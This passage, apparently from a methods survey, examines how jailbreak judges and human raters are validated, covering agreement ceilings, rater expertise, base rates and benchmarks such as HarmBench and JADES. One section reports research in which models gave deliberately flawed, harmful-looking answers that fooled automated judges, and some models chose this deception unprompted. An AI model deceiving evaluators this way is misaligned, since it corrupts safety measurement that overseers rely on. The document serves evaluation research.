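This can happen even if nobody tunes a judge on the test set. Researchers who write both the raters' instructions and the judge's prompt will normally put the same criterion in both, as with StrongREJECT. JailMeter counts an attack as successful only if the response captures the malicious intent and answers the request completely, which is almost exactly the rule Huang and colleagues used for the human labels. A competing judge that counts partial answers as successes would lose points on JailMeter-Eva simply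 because it defines success differently.

Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned judge had a further advantage, because its 35,000 training examples and the main test set came from the same pool of prompts and responses. Their other judge, in which several copies of GPT-4 score a response and vote on it, had the best F1 score on the main set but did worse than two older classifiers on WildGuardTest.

Chu and colleagues limited one source of bias by taking the cut-offs for JADES from earlier work on rating scales instead of fitting them to their own labels. JADES ranked first in Mu's comparison on JailMeter-Eva, another team's set. That result is better evidence for JADES than its higher score on Chu and colleagues' own set.

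### The MLCommons labels and error rates

Maple and colleagues had nine people label the same 40 outputs independently. They report reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement, but do not name the statistic. Raters can agree on the verdict and still disagree on the scores. For example, if one rater gives a response 2 for legitimization and 1 for enablement, and another gives the reverse, both have called it a violation.

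After this check, one person labelled the other 819 outputs. The 0.88 shows that nine people could apply the standard consistently to a small sample, but it doesn't measure that one person's accuracy. The 819 outputs have no second label, so a personal habit, such as one annotator's preference for "refusal" in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, could go undetected. Maple and colleagues say the labels seemed to vary less between raters than between the systems that wrote the responses, and they plan to sample more systems next time. However, their evidence on variation between raters comes only from the 40 shared outputs.

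MLCommons chose a judge made up of several models, which checks for refusals, decodes any disguised text, assigns the two scores and applies the rule for the hazard. It missed 16.4% of the violating responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Maple and colleagues call this the best balance among the candidates they tested and say that they tuned the judge to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false alarms. They acknowledge that both error rates are above their target.

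The true error rates on similar outputs may be somewhat higher, because the team used the labelled set to compare models and settings and to select the ensemble. A judge chosen for its results on a set usually does slightly worse on new outputs. The set also contains no outputs from two of the benchmark's 12 attacks, which the team added later. The published results cover 11 attacks, so at least one of those has no human-labelled outputs in the set.

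On the benchmark's full set of outputs, however, the false positive rate must be far lower than 37.9%. A judge that flagged 37.9% of harmless responses would report an unsafe rate of about 38% for a system that never produced harmful output. The benchmark reports 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% under attack, so the judge can flag at most about 19% of the harmless responses to attacks, unless it flags harmless responses more often than harmful ones. Putting the measured error rates and the 18.7% into the formula given earlier gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible.

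The labelled outputs were therefore harder to judge than those in the benchmark run. They may include fewer plain refusals, and they come from a different group of systems (12 instead of 8). Because of this difference, readers cannot use the published error rates to correct the published unsafe rates. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise estimates, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another. Such grading is valid only if the judge makes similar errors on every system, and they acknowledge that it may not.

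These errors are one reason MLCommons withheld the results for each system on each hazard. It published an overall grade for each system, but gave hazard results only as averages over all eight systems. A member organisation had proposed publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted this condition but could not meet it. The judge returns a yes or a no without a measure of confidence, so a margin of error would have covered sampling variation but not the judge's mistakes. Each hazard also had only 24 requests, which the team reused with every attack.

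The human labels could not have filled that gap either. The benchmark covers 11 hazards and the labelled set has only 15 requests, so at least four hazards had one labelled request or none.

MLCommons also considered how an attacker might use the results. It expects never to publish individual systems' results on indiscriminate weapons, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and a lack of specialist knowledge holds most attackers back. It does expect to publish each system's results on child sexual exploitation in a later release, because child-safety experts advised that organisations working against such abuse would benefit from knowing how each system performs.

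## Who the raters are and what they can check

Adding raters makes a label more reliable only if they can spot errors in the output. Raters who lack the relevant knowledge may all accept the same wrong answer. Many validations ask raters to judge whether instructions on subjects such as chemistry or hacking are useful, but few of these raters know the subject well enough to check.

### Who labels and what they know

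The raters are often the researchers themselves, as in the study by Wan and colleagues and for about a third of the outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Contracted labellers rated the rest of those outputs and the StrongREJECT responses. Other studies use experts, but experts have different kinds of knowledge. The six reviewers in *GuidedBench* were safety experts, and someone who knows how language models fail can't necessarily tell whether a chemical recipe works.

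Anyone can see whether a response refuses, changes the subject or stays vague. Chu and colleagues give the example of a bomb recipe that lists flour and sugar among its materials, which most people would recognise as useless. Few raters would notice the error in their other example, a response that names the right materials but gives the wrong proportions.

Wan and colleagues found while labelling that annotators' knowledge limited what they could check. An annotator with programming experience can judge whether a code snippet would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history or geography of an unfamiliar country. The team's written criterion did not prevent this, because applying it required facts the annotator didn't know.

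Measuring how much expertise changes the labels would require subject experts and lay raters to label the same outputs. Among the validations described so far, *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest. Its researchers reviewed 90 assignments by contracted labellers and agreed with them on 95%. But the reviewers were AI researchers, and their criterion accepted wrong or unworkable content. The result therefore shows that contracted labellers can learn to apply a rule the way its authors do, but not that either group could spot a false answer.

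### Harmful-sounding answers that are wrong

In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count such answers, which they called hallucinations. The term covered false instructions as well as responses that drift off topic, contradict the request or make no sense. Their judging system, BabyBLUE, runs the *HarmBench* classifier first, then applies further checks to the responses the classifier accepts. Depending on the request, it runs code in an isolated environment or compares a chemical or biological answer with a reference answer written by a volunteer expert.

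Two groups of experts reviewed 200 outputs and judged 90 of them harmful. The agreement figures below follow from the published counts.

| Judge | Harmful outputs caught (of 90) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 110) | Precision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 40 | 55 | 42% | 48% |
| *HarmBench* classifier | 70 | 40 | 64% | 70% |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 86% | 84% |

The extra checks removed 29 of the classifier's 40 false positives and only two real successes. The counts don't show how many of the 40 were factually wrong, since some may have been incoherent or irrelevant, which a lay rater would also have noticed. Half the sample came from a dataset that Mei and colleagues built around requests where hallucinations are hard to detect. Some false positives may also reflect a different criterion, because *HarmBench* accepts code that doesn't run.

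In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspect that both models in an automated evaluation contribute to the problem through a "hallucination loop", in which a jailbroken model imitates the language of crime and the judge mistakes the imitation for real knowledge. To separate imitation from knowledge, they asked models knowledge questions about dangerous subjects without using a jailbreak. Attack success rates did not match what the models knew, and judges tended to rely on toxic wording. Wording is an unreliable sign of harm because, as Mu points out, a response can be toxic without answering the request, and a harmful answer can sound neutral.

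Mei and colleagues found that their extra checks lowered success rates less for closed commercial models than for open ones, and took this to mean that the closed models hallucinate less. The problem might shrink over time if better models make fewer honest mistakes, but a model can also give a wrong answer on purpose.

### Deliberately flawed answers

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with responses that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. They removed refusals and scored the remaining responses with eight published judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fakes from Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.77 with Llama Guard, the strictest judge, and 0.99 with the *HarmBench* classifier. A few models scored much lower, including GPT-5, whose answers averaged 0.15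 across the judges. Llama Guard did best overall, but the researchers attribute this to its tendency to miss harmful outputs in general.

More capable models wrote more convincing fakes. In one example, the open model QwQ-32B explained how to synthesise "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists. Panfilov and colleagues argue that neither non-experts nor weaker language models can check a chemical recipe from a frontier model. Their scores are evidence only about the language models, but the example makes it plausible that lay raters would accept the same fakes.

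It is also hard to prove that the answers were wrong, so the researchers turned to school mathematics problems rewritten around harmful topics, where anyone can check the result. They found problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, then told it to deceive on the harmful version. A wrong answer was therefore probably deliberate. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to detect dishonesty. For QwQ-32B, the probe separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones with an F1 score of 0.96.

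The probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers that each of three larger models gave to harmful requests, and fewer than 5% of their responses to ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the models were trying to deceive, but weaker evidence that every recipe was useless, because a model may intend to sabotage a procedure and still leave most of it correct. The probe worked poorly on small models, with an F1 score of 0.08 for the smallest.

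*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* tested newer judges on 154 responses from the same collection of dishonest answers. The responses came from models that had chosen deception over refusal when offered both. Every judge used the same underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash. The paper also tested the judges on 137 everyday how-to guides, with the steps rearranged into either another workable order or one that put a step before something it depended on. The last two columns show how often reordering changed a judge's verdict on guides it had accepted in their original order.

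| Judge | Flawed answers accepted | Verdict changed, workable order | Verdict changed, broken order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grading prompt | 57.8% | 26.6% | 71.9% |
| Plain prompt with web search | 57.1% | 13.3% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| JADES | 79.2% | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% | 7.8% | 16.9% |
| SEAV (the paper's own judge) | 42.2% | 9.6% | 61.0% |

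Web search changed the total for the plain prompt by only one response. StrongREJECT accepted nearly everything, probably because it scores how specific and convincing a response is, and a good fake does well on both. SEAV looks up each step separately and checks the order, but it accepted 65 of the 154 answers. Some of those answers may have been correct, since nobody independently confirmed that each response was wrong.

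The reordered guides show a different weakness. Raters don't need subject expertise to see that some steps are out of order, such as icing a cake before baking it. But when the steps were reordered, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on only 2 of the 136 guides it had accepted. Lay raters may catch some errors that judges miss. Such errors could matter in practice, because about 40% of the 807 responses the researchers sampled from five jailbreak datasets were step-by-step procedures.

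### When the judge and the rater share a blind spot

If neither the judge nor the rater can check a claim, both have to go by how the response sounds. They will then often make the same mistake, which a validation will count as agreement.

Suppose two versions of the detective-novel chatbot each give 100 replies, and an attack succeeds only if the reply names the real murderer. Each version names the murderer in 20 replies, names someone else in 30 and names no one in 50. The older version invents clumsy explanations, so a rater who hasn't read the book still rejects many of the wrong answers. The newer version invents convincing ones, so the same rater rejects fewer.

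| | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names the rater accepts | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong names the judge accepts | 15 | 30 |
| Wrong names both accept | 7 | 30 |
| Agreement between judge and rater | 89% | 100% |
| Judge's accuracy, according to someone who knows the book | 85% | 70% |
| Success rate the judge reports (true rate: 20%) | 35% | 50% |

Agreement rises by 11 points while accuracy falls by 15. A second lay rater would not reveal the problem, because they would accept the same 30 wrong names, and the high inter-annotator agreement would make the labels look more trustworthy.

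Chu and colleagues' results for JADES may contain a real case of this. The judge agreed with human raters on 98.5% of the JailbreakQR outputs, whose questions have no reference answers. The researchers then collected 50 harmful questions with reference answers from Wikipedia and generated 200 responses to them. On these, JADES was right 97% of the time with a fact-checking module and less than 87% of the time without it.

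The JailbreakQR raters may have missed the same factual errors as the judge, which could explain the gap. The new responses may also have contained more errors, since the researchers wanted to test fact-checking. An expert review of the JailbreakQR labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

Fact-checking did not help JADES reject the deliberately flawed answers, and it accepted slightly more of them than it did without fact-checking. The two tests used different questions and may have used different underlying models, so their results are hard to compare. But a fact found on Wikipedia is easier to check than a detail in a long procedure, especially if the writer has tried to hide the error.

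Reference answers save expert time. The expert writes or checks one answer per request, and lay raters or a judge can then compare any number of responses with it, as in BabyBLUE and the *GuidedBench* checklists. For 100 requests and 10,000 responses, the expert prepares only 100 answers. The method works best when there is only one right answer. If a task can be done in several ways, a rater who relies on the reference may reject a correct method that the expert didn't list.

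### When the facts don't matter

All this assumes that a successful attack must produce something that works. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) makes this explicit by requiring detailed, accurate guidance. Someone testing only whether an attack gets past safety training can reject that assumption and count as a success any answer the model should have refused to give, even a useless one.

Under such a rule, trained lay raters are probably enough. They only have to decide whether the response carries out the request, and the 95% agreement between contracted labellers and researchers suggests they can do this well. Paying a chemist to check the recipe would be a waste, because the result could not change the label. Raters also don't have to judge how useful a mostly correct recipe would be, which depends on who uses it. A beginner might fail because of one wrong step that a trained chemist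 would quickly correct.

Deliberate deception complicates this position. A model that sabotages its answer has arguably not complied, and Panfilov and colleagues do not regard it as jailbroken. If the criterion is the model's willingness to help, raters would have to distinguish a mistake from deliberate sabotage, and the two may look identical. If success is instead defined as the appearance of compliance, lay raters can judge it, but a model that protects the public by giving useless answers would get the same score as one that gives real help.

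It is unclear how often models fake compliance without being told to. When Panfilov and colleagues let models choose between deceiving, refusing and complying, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on chose deception in about 19% of cases, while GPT-5 almost never did. Their prompt described the deceptive option and gave an example, so these rates may be higher than in ordinary use. The researchers also cite red-team reports from OpenAI and Anthropic of responses that seemed to comply but were safe, which caused errors in automated scoring.

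Raters who saw the model's written reasoning could sometimes recognise deception without subject knowledge. GPT-5, given the reasoning and the answer, detected QwQ-32B's deliberately wrong mathematics as well as the probe did. Panfilov and colleagues think this worked because the model often wrote down its intention to deceive. Human raters could read the same admissions. This would require developers to make the reasoning available, and it would fail for models that don't reveal their intentions there.

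### Where a rater comes from

Raters need a different kind of knowledge to judge responses to requests for misinformation. A fake news story is supposed to be false, so the rater has to judge whether people would believe it. Someone who lives in the town where the story is set may notice that the story names the wrong mayor, while an outsider may find it plausible. Wan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people in different languages and cultures can judge the same content differently.

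Their own labels could be sensitive to this. Of the 35 successes that OpenAI Moderation missed, 23 were responses to misinformation requests. At least 23 of the 48 successes in the human labels therefore depended on one person's sense of what readers would find plausible. An annotator from another country could have labelled some of them differently. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the annotators' relevant expertise along with the labels.

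## Disagreement between raters as a limit on measurable accuracy

When two people label the same output differently, no judge can match both. A validation therefore counts some correct verdicts as errors, so even a judge that was always right would score below 100%. The size of the shortfall depends on why the raters disagree.

### The ceiling when raters err independently

Suppose each output has one correct yes-or-no label and each of two raters finds it with probability q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

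human agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

The two experts in *GuidedBench* agreed on 93.43% of the instances they labelled. Solving the equation for 0.9343 gives a q of about 0.966. A perfect judge matches a rater whenever the rater is right, so it would match one of these experts on about 96.6% of instances. This is higher than the experts' agreement with each other because only the expert makes mistakes when compared with a perfect judge.

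A majority vote raises the limit on measurable accuracy. The majority of three such raters is wrong only if at least two of them err on the same output, so it is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 99.7%. A judge that is right 95% of the time would also score higher, at about 94.7% against the majority compared with about 91.9% against a single rater.

Independent labeling errors by human raters explain little of the gap between published judges and a perfect score. The three experts in *JailbreakBench* agreed on about 95% of the attack outputs. If their errors were independent, this implies that each expert was right on 97.4% of the outputs and their majority on 99.8%. The best judge matched the majority on 90.7%. Such errors could account for only a fraction of a point of that 9.3-point shortfall, unless the benign examples in the judge's test were much harder to label.

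### Shared mistakes

The calculation fails if the judge and the raters tend to be wrong about the same outputs. With yes-or-no labels, two labellers who are both wrong agree. If the judge is wrong on a share e_J of outputs, the rater on a share e_R, and both on a share b, then

agreement = 1 − e_J − e_R + 2b

A perfect judge scores 1 − e_R when measured against a rater's labels, where e_R is the rater's error rate. A flawed judge scores higher if more than half of its mistakes fall on outputs that the rater also gets wrong (2b > e_J, where e_J is the judge's error rate and b is the share of outputs that both get wrong). If the errors were independent, only 3.4% of the judge's mistakes would coincide with those of a *GuidedBench* expert.

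Mistakes that the raters share also make the calculated ceiling too high. For example, every rater might mislabel the same 5% of outputs and make independent errors on the rest, just often enough to bring their agreement to 93.43%.

| Raters' mistakes | Judge | Match with one rater | Match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent only | Always right | 96.6% | 99.7% |
| Independent, plus 5% that everyone shares | Always right | 91.6% | 94.6% |
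| Independent, plus 5% that everyone shares | Makes the shared mistakes and no others | 96.6% | 99.6% |

Human agreement is the same in every row, so a reader can't use it to determine which row applies. When the raters share mistakes, the flawed judge scores five points higher than the perfect one, even when both are measured against the majority vote of three raters.

### When a model agrees with people more than they agree with each other

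In *GuidedBench*, DeepSeek-V3 agreed with expert A on 97.14% of instances and with expert B on 94.86%. The first figure is above the 96.6% ceiling by about half a point, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points for 700 instances, so it is only weak evidence that the model and expert A made the same mistakes. The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the two experts were equally accurate, which the other figures make doubtful.

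Huang and colleagues published the rates at which expert A, expert B and DeepSeek-V3 agreed on 700 instances. If all three labelled every instance yes or no, those rates imply that they were unanimous on 649, while expert B was outvoted on 31, expert A on 15 and DeepSeek-V3 on 5. If their errors were independent, these counts fit accuracies of 97.8% for expert A, 95.5% for expert B and 99.3% for DeepSeek-V3. A perfect judge would then score about 97.8% against expert A's labels, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.1%.

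The 99.3% figure depends entirely on the assumption that the two experts and the model make errors independently. If all three were wrong on 35 of the 649 instances where they agreed, every published percentage would be the same, but the model would be right on only about 94% of instances. The published figures are compatible with either a model that is better than both experts or one that makes the same mistakes they do.

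*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice assistants, found a similar result, with a more obvious way for shared mistakes to arise. It had people check a judge's pass-or-fail decisions on assistants' responses to conversations among several speakers. The judge agreed with people on 82.6% of decisions (kappa 0.63), and people agreed with each other on 79.3% (kappa 0.56). If errors were independent, the people would be right about 88% of the time and the judge about 93%.

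However, the raters saw the judge's written evidence while they labelled. Evidence that misdescribed a response could have led a rater to the same wrong answer as the judge. Seeing the same evidence could also have made the raters agree more with one another. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator, but a judge whose evidence influenced the raters would produce the same result.

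### Slips and ambiguous outputs

Every output discussed so far has had one correct label. A tired rater might miss the sentence in which the detective-novel chatbot names the murderer, but would probably correct that mistake on a second reading. Now suppose the chatbot says only that the murderer is "the last person the detective would suspect", and the criterion doesn't cover hints. Two careful raters could then disagree without either making a mistake.

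Ambiguity produces a different ceiling. If it caused all the disagreement in *GuidedBench*, and each expert picked a label at random whenever both were defensible, 13.1% of the instances would have to be ambiguous to give 93.43% agreement, because random picks coincide half the time. A judge that was right on every clear instance would then match one expert on 93.4% of all instances. It would match the majority of three experts equally often, because a majority of random picks is itself random. This is an extreme case, since the benchmark's checklists were meant to leave little room for interpretation, but it shows that extra raters may not raise the ceiling.

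Researchers can help separate slips from differences of interpretation by having the same person relabel some outputs after a few weeks. Slips will mostly disappear, and considered interpretations will mostly remain. Researchers can also check whether the disagreements run mostly in one direction. The one-sided disagreements over "refusal" in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* look like a difference of interpretation. In *GuidedBench*, it would help to know whether expert B usually marked items present that expert A marked absent, or whether the 46 disagreements went both ways.

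### Letting raters mark more than one label

Researchers can also ask the raters directly which ratings they consider reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study "indeterminate" tasks, in which several ratings are defensible. They compare forced choice, in which the rater picks one option, with response-set rating, in which the rater marks every reasonable option.

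For a yes-or-no question, a rater may think "yes", "no" or "either", but forced choice records only "yes" or "no". Guerdan and colleagues model how a rater's opinion becomes a recorded label:

1. The rater has a stable set of labels that they would endorse after careful reading.
2. Lapses of attention may add a label to that set or remove one.
3. If the task allows only one answer, the rater picks one label from what remains.

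Even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices provably do not reveal the full set of answers each rater considers reasonable unless every possible set has its own option. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" solves the problem if raters are told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

Forcing raters to choose one label can make the worse judge score higher if the raters and the better judge resolve ambiguous cases in opposite directions. In an invented set of 100 replies from the detective-novel chatbot, 20 clearly reveal the ending, 50 clearly don't, and 30 only hint at it. Raters who must choose one label call the hints harmless. A careless judge does the same but mislabels 5 of the 70 clear replies, so it agrees with the raters on 95% of the set. A strict judge labels every clear reply correctly but calls the hints harmful, so it agrees with them on only 70%. If raters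 could give a hint both labels, and either counted as correct, the careless judge would still score 95% but the strict judge would score 100%.

In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, lapses usually affected judge selection less than forced choice did, because lapses change only the human labels, while forced choice also changes the judge's. Lapses did distort estimates of how common a property was, and an attack success rate is such an estimate. The simulations also suggest that better questions can save money, since one rating per output on a task with an option for every case selected judges as good as those selected with three ratings per output on a forced-choice task.

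The researchers then tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity in Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments with human ratings. Because the dataset contains only forced choices, they had to assume how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge would agree with people on whether to allow or block a comment.

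| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chosen by agreement with the majority label | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

If the true share is 30%, the usual method picks a judge about a third worse than the best one, which fits the 34% loss Guerdan and colleagues emphasise. At 20% or less, it picks the best judge. At 0%, one alternative measure, based on response sets, did far worse, picking a judge that matched people's decisions only 6% of the time. The case study is therefore good evidence that the measure of agreement can change which judge is selected, but weak evidence for any particular replacement measure. Nobody measured the true share, and toxicity may leave more room for interpretation than a well-written jailbreak criterion.

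Letting raters mark a jailbreak output as "both defensible" would at least show how much the success rate depends on interpretation. In the invented example, the rate is 20% if the hints don't count and 50% if they do, a range that is lost when raters must choose a single label.

### Whether a model may stand in for a rater

A high agreement rate is not enough to decide whether a model can replace a human rater, because human raters don't always agree with the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for this question. The test requires at least three raters and a modest sample of 50 to 100 outputs.

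1. Leave out one rater. For each output, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
2. Count the outputs on which the judge did at least as well as that rater, and those on which the rater did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly larger than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
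4. Repeat this for every rater and correct for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose the judge and the rater tie on 90 of 100 outputs, the judge is closer to the other raters on 6, and the rater is closer on 4. The judge then does at least as well as the rater on 96% of outputs, and the rater does at least as well as the judge on 94%. This difference is not significant on its own, but with an allowance of ten percentage points in the judge's favor, the judge wins easily. It would still win if it were closer on 2 outputs and the rater on 5. When raters seldom disagree, as in the better jailbreak validations, a fixed allowance can determine whether the judge passes, so a paper that reports a pass should also report the allowance.

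Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models on ten datasets from various fields. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. *JailbreakBench* had three experts, but *GuidedBench* had only two and could not use the test, because leaving one out would make the other the sole standard.

The test also requires the same people to label all the outputs, which contracted labellers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws at least three human labels for each, and replaces one of them at random with the judge's label. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed labels with alpha for the human labels alone. The judge passes if alpha falls by no more than an allowed amount in at least 95% of the resamples.

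By default, the test lets a judge lower alpha, the measure of agreement between raters, by a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha), adjusted for the number of labels per output. The allowance therefore shrinks as people agree more. The raters of JailbreakQR had an alpha of 0.823, so without that adjustment, a judge could lower it to about 0.805 and still be acceptable. In a trial with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings with the standard prompt and in 95 with the best prompt for each. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of labelling is weak evidence for using the model on another.

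Neither test compares the judge with the truth. Omar and colleagues ask whether a model preserves the signal that human raters share, which includes their shared mistakes. A judge that repeats those mistakes would therefore pass more easily than one that avoids them.

### Comparing published agreement between raters

Studies of jailbreak outputs report rater agreement in different forms. The last column applies the ceiling formula wherever a yes-or-no agreement rate is available or can be calculated.

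| Study | Raters | What they labelled | Published agreement | Ceiling against one rater, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakBench* | 3 | 200 attack outputs | about 95% | 97.4% |
| *GuidedBench* | 2 | 700 instances | 93.43% | 96.6% |
| *Jailbreak Distillation* | 3 | 100 conversations | all three agreed on 91 | 96.9% |
| JailbreakQR | 3 | 400 outputs, three labels | alpha 0.823 | – |

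The 91% in *Jailbreak Distillation* is the lowest percentage because it counts only conversations on which all three raters agreed, and three people have more chances to disagree than two. In each of the other nine conversations, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so the average agreement between two raters was 94%, slightly above that in *GuidedBench*.

Raw agreement is 95% for *JailbreakBench* and less than two points lower for *GuidedBench*, but correcting for chance makes the gap much wider. Kappa is about 0.90 for *JailbreakBench* if all 110 of its harmful outputs came from attacks, while the earlier estimate for *GuidedBench* was about 0.69. Most of that difference arises because the *GuidedBench* items seem to be present so rarely, so the lower kappa doesn't mean that the experts were careless.

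Refusals raise raw agreement and kappa. Suppose two raters each label half of 200 outputs harmful, none of them refusals, and agree on 85%, for a kappa of 0.70. Adding 200 plain refusals, which both raters label harmless, raises agreement to 92.5% and kappa to 0.80, although the raters are no better at judging the difficult outputs. Two studies can therefore report different reliability for equally skilled raters just because one kept more refusals.

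Disagreement between raters complicates the results for *JailMeter*, where Huang and colleagues removed refusals to keep the outputs difficult. Ten judges scored between 29.09% and 97.27%, and the best made nine errors on 330 outputs. If one person labelled each output, a judge that shared none of that person's mistakes could be expected to reach 97.27% only if two such people would agree on at least 94.7% of outputs. Raters in *JailbreakBench* agreed at about that rate, but the *JailMeter* outputs were chosen to be hard. If people would agree on them less often, the best judge's score probably partly reflects mistakes or interpretations it shares with the labeller.

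The choice of labels also affects agreement. JailbreakQR raters had to separate partial from full success, which added a boundary they could disagree about. The MLCommons raters were likewise more consistent on the final verdict (0.88) than on the two scores behind it (0.54 and 0.63), so the verdict's reliability doesn't carry over to judgments of how harmful the responses are.

### High agreement does not prove that labels are valid

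High agreement between raters rules out some problems with their labels, but it doesn't prove the labels are correct, although researchers often cite it as proof. Raters who guessed or paid no attention would not agree far above chance, and a criterion that nobody understood would usually cause disagreement. Omar and colleagues treat even modest agreement, an alpha of 0.2 or more, as a sign that the labels contain a shared signal.

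But as the "hibiscus" definition showed, a rule can be easy to apply and still not measure harm. Improving the rule may lower agreement. If the publisher replaced "the reply contains a character's name" with "the reply gives away the ending", raters would have to judge whether a hint gives away the ending, and would probably disagree more often. A researcher who revises a criterion only to increase agreement may therefore make it worse.

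How researchers select and train raters can also raise agreement. The entry quiz for contracted labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was a sensible way to exclude people who misunderstood the task, but such a quiz also excludes people who understand it and would set a different threshold for harm.

Checking validity requires information the raters didn't have. A subject expert could relabel a random sample of the outputs on which the original raters were unanimous, because agreement statistics can't detect errors that all the raters share. If 5% of the unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error.

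## How the choice of outputs changes the agreement figure

Even with perfect human labels, a judge's agreement with people depends on which outputs they label. The same judge can agree with people on more than 90% of the outputs from an attack run but on only half of a sample from that run. The choice of outputs can therefore explain much of the gap between "over 90%" and "coin flip". Most attack attempts fail, which raises agreement, and researchers sometimes use a judge to select the outputs people label, which can lower it.

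### Rare successes

The *HarmBench* classifier's verdicts on the 1,040 responses that Wan and colleagues labelled show how rare successes raise agreement:

| | Humans: success | Humans: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: success** | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| **Judge: failure** | 21 | 986 | 1,007 |
| **Total** | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

Agreement is (27 + 986) ÷ 1,040 = 97.4%, but recall is only 27 ÷ 48 = 56%. The classifier missed almost half of the successes, but this lowered agreement by only two points because successes make up 4.6% of the responses. Calling every response a failure would have given 95.4% agreement. Chance agreement is 92.5%, so kappa is (0.974 − 0.925) ÷ (1 − 0.925), or about 0.65.

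All eight evaluators in the study agreed with the human labels on more than 90% of the responses. Even OpenAI Moderation, which had the lowest kappa, reached 92.3%, although its recall was only 27% and labeling every response a failed jailbreak would have scored three points higher. Readers can spot such cases if the paper reports the score of a constant judge (one that always gives the more common label) next to the agreement figure. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports this score and kappa alongside agreement for a test on 54 responses, and concludes that its judge should not be used for grading.

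The effect of the base rate follows from a short formula:

agreement = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

The table applies it to the *HarmBench* classifier. Recall stays at 56% and the false positive rate at 0.6%, the values from the 1,040 responses, and only the share of successes changes.

| Base rate | Agreement | Constant judge | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
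| 0.1% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.15 | 9% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0.52 | 48% |
| 4.6% (as labelled) | 97.4% | 95.4% | 0.65 | 82% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 80.0% | 0.66 | 96% |
| 50% | 77.8% | 50.0% | 0.56 | 99% |

Agreement falls by more than 20 points from the top row to the bottom, although the judge is equally good at recognising a success in every row. Kappa corrects for some of this but also depends on the base rate. Here it stays fairly stable for base rates between 5% and 50%, but drops sharply when successes are very rare because a few false alarms then outnumber the real successes. This makes it hard to compare kappas from samples with very different base rates.

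In practice the error rates change too, because a sample with fewer successes usually contains more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. All eight evaluators judged 918 of the 1,040 responses unsuccessful. At most three of those were human-labelled successes, because Llama Guard 3 missed only three successes in total. Without the 918, the *HarmBench* classifier's agreement drops from 97.4% to between 78% and 80%, and its false positive rate rises from 0.6% to about 8%. OpenAI Moderation's agreement drops from 92.3% to between 34% and 37%. These drops show how much of a high agreement figure can come from refusals, although they exaggerate the difficulty of the remaining responses, because the 918 removed were only those that every evaluator rejected, nearly always correctly.

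Recall is also hard to measure when successes are rare. The classifier caught 27 of the 48 successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%. Even with 1,040 labels, it is unclear whether the classifier misses a third of the successes or more than half.

### Outputs that a judge selected

If people label only the outputs that judge A flagged as harmful, judge A's agreement with them equals its precision, the share of flagged outputs that people also call harmful. If the researchers then select equal numbers of outputs that people labelled harmful and harmless, judge A's agreement is exactly 50% because it flagged all of them, however accurate it is on the full set.

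Suppose an attack run produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. Judge A flags 90 of the harmful outputs and 327 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate 3.3%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Outputs people label | Share harmful | Judge A's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1% | 96.6% |
| 100 harmful and 100 harmless, chosen at random | 50% | 93% |
| The 417 that judge A flagged | 21.6% | 21.6% |
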